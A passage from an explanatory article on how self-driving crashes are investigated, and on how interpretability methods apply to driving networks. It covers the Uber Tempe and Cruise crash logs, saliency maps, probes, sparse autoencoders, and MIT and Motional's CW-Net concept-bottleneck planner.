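Just before the crash, the pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to walk across the robotaxi's lane, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during that time. California's vehicle code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or take other action as needed for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation. Lawyers could dispute this, since the car didn't hit her during that first crossing and the code allows for action other than slowing down.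 But they could argue the whole question using only the recorded speeds and positions, which is the advantage of judging a car by a high-level principle.

A log also can't help officials who don't see what is in it. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators that day but didn't mention the dragging, and connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings. Cruise left the dragging out of the first written report that the road-safety agency NHTSA required, and out of the next one, which it filed on 11 October. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement, when it dragged the pedestrian.

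In November, Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. According to the company's description, which NHTSA quotes, the collision detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still. The description does not mention the error about the pedestrian's position.

Both published reports come from firms that Cruise had hired, Quinn Emanuel and Exponent. Koopman recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that Quinn Emanuel's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, although GM was also the firm's client. Exponent inspected the data frame by frame, but it did so at Cruise, using Cruise's display software and with help from Cruise employees. Exponent also said it didn't have time to evaluate every relevant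 aspect of the driving software.

### What an end-to-end system would leave to log

If an end-to-end system had been driving in Tempe, it could still have stored the sensor recordings, the software version, the car's speed and every trajectory the network produced. At 45 mph, waypoints set at half-second intervals are about 10 metres apart. The investigators could have worked out when the system began to respond by finding the moment when the waypoints first moved closer together or bent to one side.

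The investigators couldn't have filled in the columns for classification and predicted path. If the waypoints had stayed 10 metres apart until the last second, the network might have failed to detect the woman, or represented her as a vehicle in the next lane or as a pedestrian who was going to wait. An engineer would want to know which, because more training examples of people with bicycles might fix a detection failure but do little to correct a wrong prediction that a pedestrian will wait.

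The Cruise prediction model shows this difficulty on a small scale. Investigators could read the model's inputs and outputs, and the planner then applied its rules to those outputs. In an end-to-end system, a model of that kind would produce most of the car's behaviour. Investigators would have found only waypoints that led forward after the car had stopped, not a rule that confused a frontal collision with a side impact.

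Engineers could recover some of the missing information by editing the recorded scene and replaying it. Uber's re-run of the Tempe data shows that replaying a crash is practical, although Uber itself ran the software and reported the result. For an end-to-end system, such experiments would be a main source of evidence, so it would matter more whether investigators could run them independently.

A maker could also store an object list like EMMA's alongside the trajectory, which would make the log look much like Uber's. But Uber's path prediction used the label "bicycle", so the label was part of the cause of the car's behavior, whereas an end-to-end network's object list might not affect its trajectory.

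### Whether a good log is enough

The Tempe investigation is strong evidence that accountability doesn't require explaining the network. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported occasionally encountering people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered such pedestrians. Whatever caused the wrong labels, Uber can be strongly criticized for building a system that didn't anticipate these crossings when it had good reason to expect them.

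The NTSB's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps its accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A court would need to get the data and design documents some other way, but it could then judge the decision to hold back braking for a second just as the investigators did.

The opposing view is that a log traces a crash to an earlier error without explaining that error. The car failed to brake because the system predicted the wrong path, and it predicted the wrong path because it had the wrong label and had discarded the earlier positions. The log doesn't show why the label was wrong. Without that explanation, nobody can say which other people the classifier would get wrong, or how often. This matters more for deciding whether the cars should go back on the road than for deciding who was responsible for a crash.

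Engineers can sometimes make a classifier's errors less dangerous without explaining them. Uber revised its software to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changed, and Cruise decided to treat unclassified objects as vulnerable people. A modular system allows this because it has a point after the classifier where engineers can insert such rules. In an end-to-end system, they would have to retrain the network and test whether the fault had gone, or add a separate check on the finished trajectory.

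Once outsiders had access to the logs from these two crashes, they could use them to hold the companies responsible for their design choices, but not to predict the next error of the trained parts. An end-to-end system has fewer hand-written rules to examine, so a judgement about the company would have to rest more on how it trained and tested the network. If the maker had seen the network miss people with bicycles in 3 of 1,000 simulated crossings and released it anyway, that would be in its test records, not in the car's log. A legal duty to store data from the seconds around a crash would not cover those records.

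## Heat maps and probes applied to finished driving networks

The log of an end-to-end network has no labels, so crash investigators who want to know what the network took the cyclist for have to examine the network itself. They can work out which pixels affected the trajectory, which gives a heat map. They can also read the network's intermediate numbers, or change them and see whether the driving changes. Heat maps take little computation but are easy to misread, and changing the intermediate numbers gives much better evidence of cause. Researchers who combined these methods in 2026 found real faults in two driving planners, but could name only part of what they found inside the planners.

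### How to make a heat map

The technical name for a heat map of this kind is a saliency map. It colours each pixel of an image by how much that pixel affects one number in the network's output. For the cyclist, the number could be the planned braking y, which was 4 m/s². The simplest method has three steps:

1. Run the camera image through the network to get y.
2. For each pixel i with brightness xᵢ, compute the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ. It measures how much y would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.
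3. Colour the pixels by the size of their derivatives.

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the planned braking by 0.002 m/s², the derivative of the braking with respect to that pixel is 0.2. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the pixels, without changing the parameters as training does. A map therefore takes little more computing than a driving decision.

This method is limited because a derivative only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose the network's evidence for a cyclist is a number e between 0 and 1, and the network brakes at 10e m/s² up to a limit of 4 m/s². If e is 1, slightly weaker evidence would still leave the braking at its limit, so the derivative is zero. The map therefore leaves the cyclist dark, even though the cyclist is the only reason for braking.

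A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄, such as a black one, and blending it gradually into the real image x. It averages each pixel's derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 10 until e reaches 0.4 and zero after that. Its average is 4, so the method attributes all 4 m/s² of braking to the evidence for a cyclist.

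*TuringPAI* (2026), a paper about AI models that run on a vehicle's own hardware, uses integrated gradients to relate planned trajectories to the images from seven cameras. In a daytime left turn, the maps for two versions of the model both highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. The paper compares the maps only by eye. They look convincing because a good driver would watch the same three road users, but that does not show that they are faithful to the model's computation.

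### Fitting a simple model around one decision

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") fits a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the network near one input. It needs no derivatives or access to the inside of the network. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) lists LIME among the methods that industrial developers often add to a finished perception network.

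To explain the stop for the cyclist, LIME would divide the camera image into patches and make many copies with different patches greyed out. It would run the network on each copy and record the braking. Then it would fit a weighted sum that predicts the braking from which patches are visible, giving more influence to copies that more closely resemble the original, and use each patch's weight as the explanation.

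The result can be misleading even in a tiny example. A network might brake at 4 m/s² if either of two patches, the rider or the bicycle, is visible. There are four possible copies, and the network brakes for three of them. If all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is 1 m/s², plus 2 for the rider and 2 for the bicycle. This sum correctly treats the two patches as equally important, but it predicts 5 m/s² for the real scene instead of 4, and 1 m/s² for an empty road instead of 0, because a weighted sum cannot express "either is enough". Weighted sums fail on the lane rule discussed earlier for a similar reason.

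The grey patches themselves may also affect the network's response, because no street in its training images had them.

### Maps that survive the loss of everything the network learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google (2018) found a simple way to catch some unfaithful heat maps. They reasoned that if a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights (most of a network's parameters) in trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output.

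The plain derivative map changed, and so did the coarser map that Grad-CAM makes from one of the network's late layers. Two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, gave almost the same maps whatever happened to the weights. Guided backpropagation discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in any picture and needs no training. Such a map would pick out cyclists and vans in any street scene, regardless of what the network had learned.

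In the integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the output, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own change from the baseline, which leaves traces of the image in the map. A recognisable cyclist in a map like those in *TuringPAI* is therefore weak evidence on its own.

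In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. The integrated-gradients maps changed, but they still showed the object's shape so clearly that an analyst could have taken them for genuine explanations.

Later work has qualified some of these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the weight test depends on the images. Its images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the derivatives unmodified do react to random weights, but that the result depends on how the researcher randomises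 the weights. A method that fails the 2018 test may therefore still be useful on other images.

A method that passes the weight test can still be unfaithful. Patapati and colleagues cite a review which found that Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed, sometimes highlights road edges that a driving system never used. This evidence is second-hand, and Patapati and colleagues are promoting a rival approach, but it's the kind of error the weight test can't detect, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

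Hiding parts of the image is a more direct check. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* builds this check into its search for decisive image regions. The paper applies the search to three end-to-end planners that use six cameras, and examines whether the resulting maps can also warn that a plan is risky.

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) instead trained a driving network to produce clearer maps. They added a term to the training error that pushes the network's internal maps to respond to different parts of the image, and they report fewer infractions in a driving simulator than with the original network. However, they judge the maps partly by how well they overlap with reference objects, which measures whether a map looks right to a person. They also measure how closely the maps track the control signals, which is nearer to faithfulness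 but still only a correlation.

### Why a probe can't show cause

Even a faithful heat map can't show whether the network represented "cyclist" or "moving object". To find out, engineers have to look at the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input. They can use a probe, which is a small classifier, to try to read a feature from these numbers.

To build a probe for cyclists, an engineer collects a few thousand scenes, half of them with a cyclist, and records the activations h₁, h₂ and so on in one layer of the driving network. She then fits weights so that w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b is positive when there is a cyclist and negative when there isn't. The driving network doesn't change. If the probe classifies 98% of new scenes correctly, the layer contains information about cyclists that a weighted sum can extract.

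In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used probes to find out why small vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, fail simple questions about traffic. They tested five models small enough for a car's computer, one of them in two versions. They used a simulator to make images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was there or which way the pedestrian was facing.

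The probes could detect whether an object was present from the middle of the image-processing part through to the last layer. They revealed no comparable representation of which way the object was facing in any model, although the spatial layout of the early activations sometimes contained this information indirectly. The features quickly became harder to detect as objects got farther away, which is a bad sign for driving because the important road user is often far away.

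In some cases, the probe could read the right answer from the activations while the model gave the wrong one. So a network can contain information without using it properly, and a successful probe doesn't show that the information affected the output.

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use to drive. Suppose h₁ is 1 when there is a cyclist, h₂ is 1 when a van's brake lights are on, and the car brakes at 4h₂ m/s². A probe can read the cyclist from h₁ without error. But if an engineer sets h₁ to zero and reruns the rest of the network, the car brakes exactly as before. If she sets h₂ to zero, it doesn't brake. In the recordings, h₁ may still correlate with braking, because vans often brake for cyclists. When the engineer sets a value herself, it no longer depends on the rest of the scene, so any change in the driving must come from that value.

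Roboticists use the same technique to control robots. According to *SteerAct* (2026), earlier studies found directions in the activations of robot-control models that are associated with which way and how fast the robot moves. The paper's method compares successful and failed runs, picks the one internal feature that best separates them, and uses it to steer the robot.

Changing activations has limits too. The engineer may set a value that no real scene would produce, and the network's response then reveals little about normal driving. The experiment also shows only that an activation affects the network's output, so the engineer may still be wrong about what it represents.

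### Thirty-two numbers that control the steering

*Exploring Latent Pathways* (Bairouk, Maras and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of intervention to a steering network. The network compresses each camera image into 32 numbers, called latent dimensions. A controller with 19 artificial neurons turns these numbers into a steering command, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them.

The researchers shifted one dimension at a time up and down by two standard deviations and kept the others fixed. They looked at which parts of the rebuilt image changed, and had another network label those parts, for instance as road or vehicle. They also fed the shifted numbers to the controller. If y₀ is the original steering command and y₊ and y₋ are the commands after the two shifts, the dimension's impact score is

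(|y₋ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₋|) / 3.

If the shifts move the command from 1 to 3 and to −1, the score is (2 + 2 + 4) / 3, or about 2.7. The scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 for the tenth of images with the largest steering errors, and from 0 to 0.5 for the tenth with the smallest. Dimension 2 varied most in the large-error group. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that this dimension may reflect things like unexpected obstacles. It could just as well reflect sharp bends, where steering is harder to predict and more sensitive to small changes.

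The readable design may also have made the steering worse. Its average test error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for a similar controller that used an ordinary image network, but the results varied so much between test rounds that the difference is uncertain.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026), a survey of driving systems that work with compressed representations of the scene, raises three objections to this method. The dimensions may not correspond to anything physical that someone could change, such as a cyclist's position. They can also differ between training runs. Finally, the method measures how the output reacts near one input, which guarantees nothing about how the car behaves once its actions affect what it sees next.

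All three are fair. If dimension 2 mixes a road edge with a shadow, an engineer can know precisely how it affects the steering without being able to say what the car reacted to. Makers also retrain their networks regularly, and dimension 2 of the new version may be unrelated to dimension 2 of the old one. As for the car's own actions, Bairouk and colleagues tested only on recordings and returned to the human driver's steering after every step. Zeng and Dong cite a study in which models with similar errors on recordings completed from 20% to 100% of their drives in a simulator.

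### Three units removed from a planner

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) reports the most thorough experiment of this kind on driving planners. It studthe two end-to-end planners GTRS and iPAD, which both score a set of candidate trajectories and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each criterion, such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

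Just before the scoring step, each planner summarises every candidate trajectory, together with the scene, as a list of numbers x. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite this list as x ≈ Dz, where z lists the values of the autoencoder's units, most of them zero for any given trajectory. Each column of the table D contains the pattern that one unit adds to x. They wanted to undo superposition, so that each unit stands for a single feature. The version they chose for GTRS has 256 units, with at most 64 active at once. Larger versions spread some features over several units and were more likely to memorise individual recordings.

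The rewritten list reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the original, but replacing the original with it lowered the planner's driving score from 0.524 to 0.496 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the missing 0.5% evidently mattered for driving.

To name the units, Motzkus and Bernhard looked at the scenes that activated each one most and made heat maps for single units. Some units responded to a car ahead, and one responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene, the left-turn unit was highly active but counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. A unit's activity can therefore show what the network detects without showing how it uses that information. They warn that the heat maps can be misleading, since a unit may stand for lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image. They also think naming every unit is generally infeasible.

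They then measured each unit's effect on each of the planner's scores. Removing every unit would have taken too much computing, so they first estimated the effects by multiplying the derivative of the score, ∂f/∂zᵢ, by the difference between the unit's value and its average. For the most promising units, they set the value to its average and recorded the actual change in the score.

These analyses exposed two faults:

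- **An unused camera.** Removing the rear camera's images from iPAD's input didn't change the units at all. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the planner never needed this camera to do well on its training data, and that other planners trained on the same data may ignore it too.
- **A shortcut for traffic lights.** In GTRS, units for "car ahead" affected the traffic-light score. A car close ahead often means a junction, so the planner had learned to use one as a sign of the other. It might therefore judge a red light less reliably when no other car is waiting there, though this would need testing. The benchmark would hardly reveal such a weakness, since the planner's result for obeying traffic lights was already 0.999.

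The analysis also showed, reassuringly, that the "car ahead" units had a much stronger effect on the collision scores for trajectories that would probably have hit the car ahead.

Finally, Motzkus and Bernhard set three units of GTRS to zero. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several scores, and units 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The table compares the planner before and after this change, with the autoencoder in place both times.

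| Measure (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The new overall score is also higher than the original planner's 0.524. The change required no retraining, and it showed more clearly than any heat map or probe could have that these units affect the driving.

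It's less clear that the three units were a specific fault. The planner made less progress and drove more cautiously, and many changes that make a car more cautious would also reduce collisions. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report the effect of removing three units at random. With a larger autoencoder of 1,024 units and nothing removed, the planner scored 0.552, which is also higher than the original, so some of the gain may not come from the choice of units.

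They also class the benchmark, NAVSIM, as open-loop, meaning the planner's choices don't play out as they would on the road. They never name the three units, so an engineer who copied the repair would get a better score without knowing what had been wrong or in which scenes the units had been useful.

### How much of a decision a circuit can explain

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular output, and circuit tracing means following the influences through it. The circuits in Motzkus and Bernhard's experiment run only from one layer of units to the scores, so they don't show how the network got from the pixels to "car ahead".

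Researchers have traced much longer circuits in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, traced how its features influenced one another in producing the next word, and checked some of the results by changing activations in the original model. They gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even in those cases they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

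That figure cannot simply be applied to driving, because a planner is a different kind of network and outputs a path rather than a word. But language model researchers can publish the prompts for which the method worked, while a crash investigator has to explain the one scene in which the car crashed.

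## A robotaxi that reports the concepts it acts on

Motzkus and Bernhard had to search a finished planner for units they could name. Engineers can also build named quantities into a planner and make its decisions depend on them. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they tested in a real car. They first described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, November 2024), a preprint (a paper released before peer review). *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. In one test, CW-Net gave a safety driver good reason to distrust a car that was stopping safely for a cyclist. But its concepts explain only one step of the decision, and they are often wrong about the scene.

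### How the concepts enter the planner

The test car had a modular system. Its perception software listed the road users around the car, and the planner turned this list, the map and the route into a trajectory. CW-Net changes only the planner, a neural network with four parts:

1. A scene encoder H compresses the scene s into a list of numbers, h = H(s).
2. A trajectory generator G proposes k candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ.
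3. A second encoder E combines the scene with each candidate, which gives another list of numbers, zᵢ = E(h, τᵢ).
4. A reward layer R turns each of these lists into a single number, the reward rᵢ. It estimates how closely the candidate resembles what a human driver would do.

The candidate with the highest reward wins:

î = argmaxᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ = R(E(h, τᵢ))

The "argmax" picks the i with the highest reward, and the car follows that trajectory. The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert human driving with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what reward would make the recorded behaviour the best choice. The numbers in zᵢ have no names, so an engineer can't tell what the reward of 1.7 for braking is based on.

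CW-Net replaces R with two new layers. The first is a concept classifier C, which turns zᵢ into one score for each named concept, such as "close to cyclist", "close to another vehicle" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The second is a new reward layer R′, which receives only these scores. The selection formula becomes:

î = argmaxᵢ r′ᵢ, where r′ᵢ = R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

Kenny and colleagues trained the two new layers together and kept the rest of the network fixed. The classifier learned from scenes labeled by type of situation, and the reward layer learned to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set had 130 million scenes, each with several labels.

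A concept-bottleneck model is a network that first predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its answer on them. Researchers had built such models for driving before CW-Net; *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, for example, describes one that predicts control commands. CW-Net differs because engineers can add it to a planner they have already trained, and because its developers tested the explanations in a real car.

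CW-Net changes the original model's last layer, which determines the planner's choice, although MIT News describes the method as leaving the model unaltered. When the car drives with CW-Net, the explanations are therefore about the new planner. For the original planner, CW-Net is a surrogate model trained to match its choices, with the weaknesses of any surrogate.

### What a concept score contributes to a choice

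The planner computes a separate set of concept scores for every candidate trajectory, which makes the display harder to interpret than it looks. Take the cyclist who rolls out from between two vans, and suppose the generator proposes three candidates. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the reward is twice the cyclist score plus the stopped-vehicle score, with both scores between 0 and 1. The numbers are made up:

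| Candidate | Close to cyclist | Approaching stopped vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Swerve left | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The car brakes. The test car's dashboard showed the scores of the chosen trajectory as percentages, so here it would show "close to cyclist: 80%". A driver would probably take this as a statement about the road and conclude that the car braked because there was a cyclist.

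The cyclist is there whichever candidate the car picks, but a concept affects the choice only if its score differs between candidates. If all three candidates had a cyclist score of 0.8, the rewards would be 1.7, 1.8 and 1.7, and the car would swerve while the display still showed 80%. The score therefore has to depend on the trajectory as well as the type of scene. In the table, braking might get the highest cyclist score because the human drivers in the training scenes with cyclists usually slowed down.

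So a full explanation of why the car braked would include the scores of the rejected candidates and how the reward layer weighs them. An engineer can print this because the planner already computes it, but a safety driver can't be expected to read it while supervising a moving car.

### Driving scores and concept errors

Adding the concepts barely affected the planner's driving performance in simulation. Kenny and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge, though slightly weak at starting from a standstill. In the 2024 preprint, adding CW-Net changed every driving measure by less than 1%. Tomov (2026), a co-author of the *Nature* paper, gives the same limit in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article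 about the paper for Motional.

That is better evidence than tests on recordings could provide, but Tomov also writes that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps. A better planner might rely on finer distinctions that a layer of named concepts would lose, so the result may not hold for Motional's current system.

The concepts were much less accurate than the driving. In the preprint, the classifier's mean accuracy on scenes it hadn't trained on was 54%. Its recall was 77%, meaning it reported a concept in 77% of the scenes that had that label. Its precision was only 23%, so more than three quarters of the concepts it reported were not among the scene's labels.

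Suppose 100 of 1,000 scenes have the label "close to cyclist". A classifier with these rates would report a cyclist in 77 of them and miss 23. It would also report a cyclist in about 258 of the other 900 scenes. The real figures are averages over many concepts, so the rates for any one concept could be far better or worse.

Some of the false alarms may come from incomplete labels. If a scene contained both a cyclist and a stopped vehicle but had a label for only one of them, correctly reporting the other would count as a false alarm. MIT News credits the large training set with making CW-Net accurate in many settings. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the validation results published with the *Nature* paper also show classification errors, and concludes that a readable label doesn't establish what is on the road.

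An explanation can correctly report why the car acted even when the concept it acted on is wrong. If the classifier reports a stopped vehicle where there is none, and the planner stops for that reason, then "approaching stopped vehicle" is still the planner's actual reason for stopping. An engineer needs to know that reason to find the fault. A passenger who sees an empty road, however, will probably think the display is broken.

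### A stop beside parked cars

All driving tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, started the self-driving mode for each test and took over if the car became unsafe. A support engineer and a researcher rode along. The dashboard showed the concept percentages next to a map with the detected objects and the planned trajectory.

In the first of the three situations that Kenny and colleagues report, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone and stayed there. The driver assumed that the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually moved the car farther from them. The probability fell, and when the driver turned self-driving back on, the car set off. Across all the tests, this concept also correlated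 with the car's speed, and a threshold that the researchers derived from that relationship matched when the car stopped and started.

This is the weakest of the three cases because the researchers used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts did not steer the car. The concept reading was therefore more like the output of a probe, which the planner didn't have to use. The driver's experiment partly makes up for this, but moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else on the lot, including the passenger zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test.

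### A stop blamed on a traffic cone

At another spot, the car stopped every time next to a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, as most people would. But shortly before each stop, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, even though no vehicle was ahead.

Kenny and colleagues removed the cone and repeated the drive. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept probability rose and fell in nearly the same way. To compare the two drives, they lined up the curves in time and calculated the distance between them, which would be zero for identical curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept probability and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when this concept's probability went above 50%.

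The cone clearly wasn't needed to make the car stop. The experiment also shows how a concept display can be useful, since the team might not have thought to try it without one. Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand the fault and eventually resolve it.

The evidence that an imaginary vehicle caused the stop is less direct. Removing the cone left other things unchanged, such as the map and the shape of the road, and any of these could also have caused the stop. The display only narrows down the possible causes. In this test the concept scores determined the planner's choice, so they must have led to the stop, and the stopped-vehicle score is the most likely cause. An engineer could confirm this by setting that score to a low value for every candidate and checking whether the planner then chooses to keep going.

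Even then, nobody would know why the network treated this piece of road as similar to scenes with a stopped vehicle. The Tempe log left a similar gap in the explanation.

### The cyclist the planner ignored

The last case is the most important because, from the outside, the car appeared able to deal with cyclists. The driver repeatedly approached a cyclist, switching on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, and the car stopped every time.

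Throughout these tests, the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers learned only afterwards that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner's input had no suitable way to represent one. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had overridden it and stopped the car.

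The driver was right to be careful, but the low reading didn't prove that the planner had a blind spot. The classifier misses nearly a quarter of labelled situations on average, and this could have been one of those misses. In that case, the planner might still have avoided the cyclist, for instance by treating the bicycle as another vehicle. It took a separate analysis to rule this out.

The reading also couldn't show how to repair the planner. In the preprint's conclusion, Kenny and colleagues suggest that the cyclist scores might be low because the training data contained too few cyclists or because the training method handled rare concepts badly. But their analysis of the test points to a different fault, which is that the planner's input may leave out cyclists. If so, collecting another 10,000 scenes with cyclists won't help until someone changes the input.

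Despite these gaps, the display showed that the backup had stopped the car, not the planner, which no one could have told from the car's behaviour alone. A driver who trusted the planner because of these stops would have been relying on the backup without knowing it, and in danger anywhere the backup didn't work.

### How far the explanations are faithful

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the new reward layer computes its rewards from the concepts alone. They are right about that layer. In the main version of CW-Net, unlike in Waymo's hybrid, information can reach the decision only through the readable concept scores. An engineer can change one score, recalculate the rewards and see which trajectory the planner would have chosen.

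But people often state the claim more broadly when they describe the system to the public. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the car can report which one. The cyclist test is a counterexample, because the car braked every time due to a backup system that doesn't use the concepts. The explanations are faithful to the planner's choice, but the car doesn't always follow that choice.

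The concepts also can't explain which trajectories the planner had to choose from, because the generator proposes them without using the concept layer. If the generator proposed only trajectories that stop, the car would stop regardless of the concept scores, but the display would still show percentages that a driver could mistake for the reason.

Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the network is as opaque as before below the level of concepts. CW-Net can show that the car is stopping because the scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, but it can't show why the network treats them as similar. An earlier system of theirs compared each situation with particular examples from the training data, called prototypes. With the phantom vehicle, this might have let an engineer look at the matching scene and spot a shared feature, such as a kerb or a shadow. CW-Net gives up this advantage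 for greater robustness and a clearer picture of which types of training scene influence the driving. Kenny and colleagues suggest that a future system could use both approaches.

### Hidden information in the concept scores

A less obvious threat to faithfulness is leakage, in which a numerical concept score contains more information than its label suggests. Leakage arises because training rewards a network for good results, and extra information that gets through the concept layer can improve them. De Santis, a researcher quoted in an Engineers Ireland article on concept-bottleneck models, warns that such a model may be using concepts its makers don't know about.

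CW-Net's formulas leave room for this. In the preprint, the classifier produces a raw score c for each concept, and the software converts it into a probability p for the display:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶜ)

This conversion is one of two that Kenny and colleagues mention. In their formula, the new reward layer receives the raw scores. A raw score of −5 gives a probability of 0.67%, and a raw score of −9 gives 0.01%. On a display in whole percentages, both look like "no cyclist". But if the reward is half the raw score, the first candidate gets −2.5 and the second −4.5, so the planner strongly prefers the first. The difference between −5 and −9 could reflect anything that training found useful, such as the width of the road. The decision would then pass through the concept "close to cyclist" without depending on cyclists.

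No single result shows that this happens in CW-Net, but the published figures make it plausible. The classifier's reports disagree with the labels very often, yet the planner drives almost exactly as well as before. If the scores carried only the meaning of their labels, errors on this scale should make the driving worse. Another possible explanation is that most driving is easy and the generator may propose mostly sensible trajectories, so even a poor choice among them gets a good driving score. Engineers could test this by rounding every concept score to yes or no and rerunning the simulations. If the driving got much worse, the planner must have been using the finer differences between scores.

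Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) propose several ways to measure leakage directly, including a measure of leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept carries information about another. These measures predicted well how models behaved when someone changed their concepts. The researchers also found strong evidence that Concept Embedding Models, a popular design that represents each concept with a list of numbers, leak substantially no matter how engineers set them up. CW-Net uses only one number per concept, which leaves less room for hidden information but still leaves some, as the example with −5 and −9 shows.

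Leakage does the most harm when someone tries to correct the system. A major attraction of concept-bottleneck models is that a person can overwrite a wrong concept and get a better answer. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found that when the input differs from the training data, leakage prevents current models from improving as they should after such corrections. They propose a new design that uses leaked information selectively.

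In the case of the phantom vehicle, an engineer might set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and find that the car still stops, because traces of the same mistake remain in the other scores. The engineer could then wrongly conclude that the stopped-vehicle concept had not contributed to the stop. Such corrections are also least reliable in places that look least like the car's training data, which is likely where the car behaves strangely and engineers most want to correct it.

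One way to reduce leakage is to choose concepts the network already uses. The method in the Engineers Ireland article does this with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Motzkus and Bernhard applied to driving planners. The autoencoder extracts a few features from a trained model, and a language model then describes each one. These concepts would fit the network better than a list engineers drew up in advance, but the descriptions could be wrong, and a driver would have no easy way to check them.

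### Whether people understood the car better

CW-Net is meant to improve a person's mental model of the car, so the tests with people matter as much as faithfulness. The preprint and the *Nature* paper report different studies, and the later ones are more convincing.

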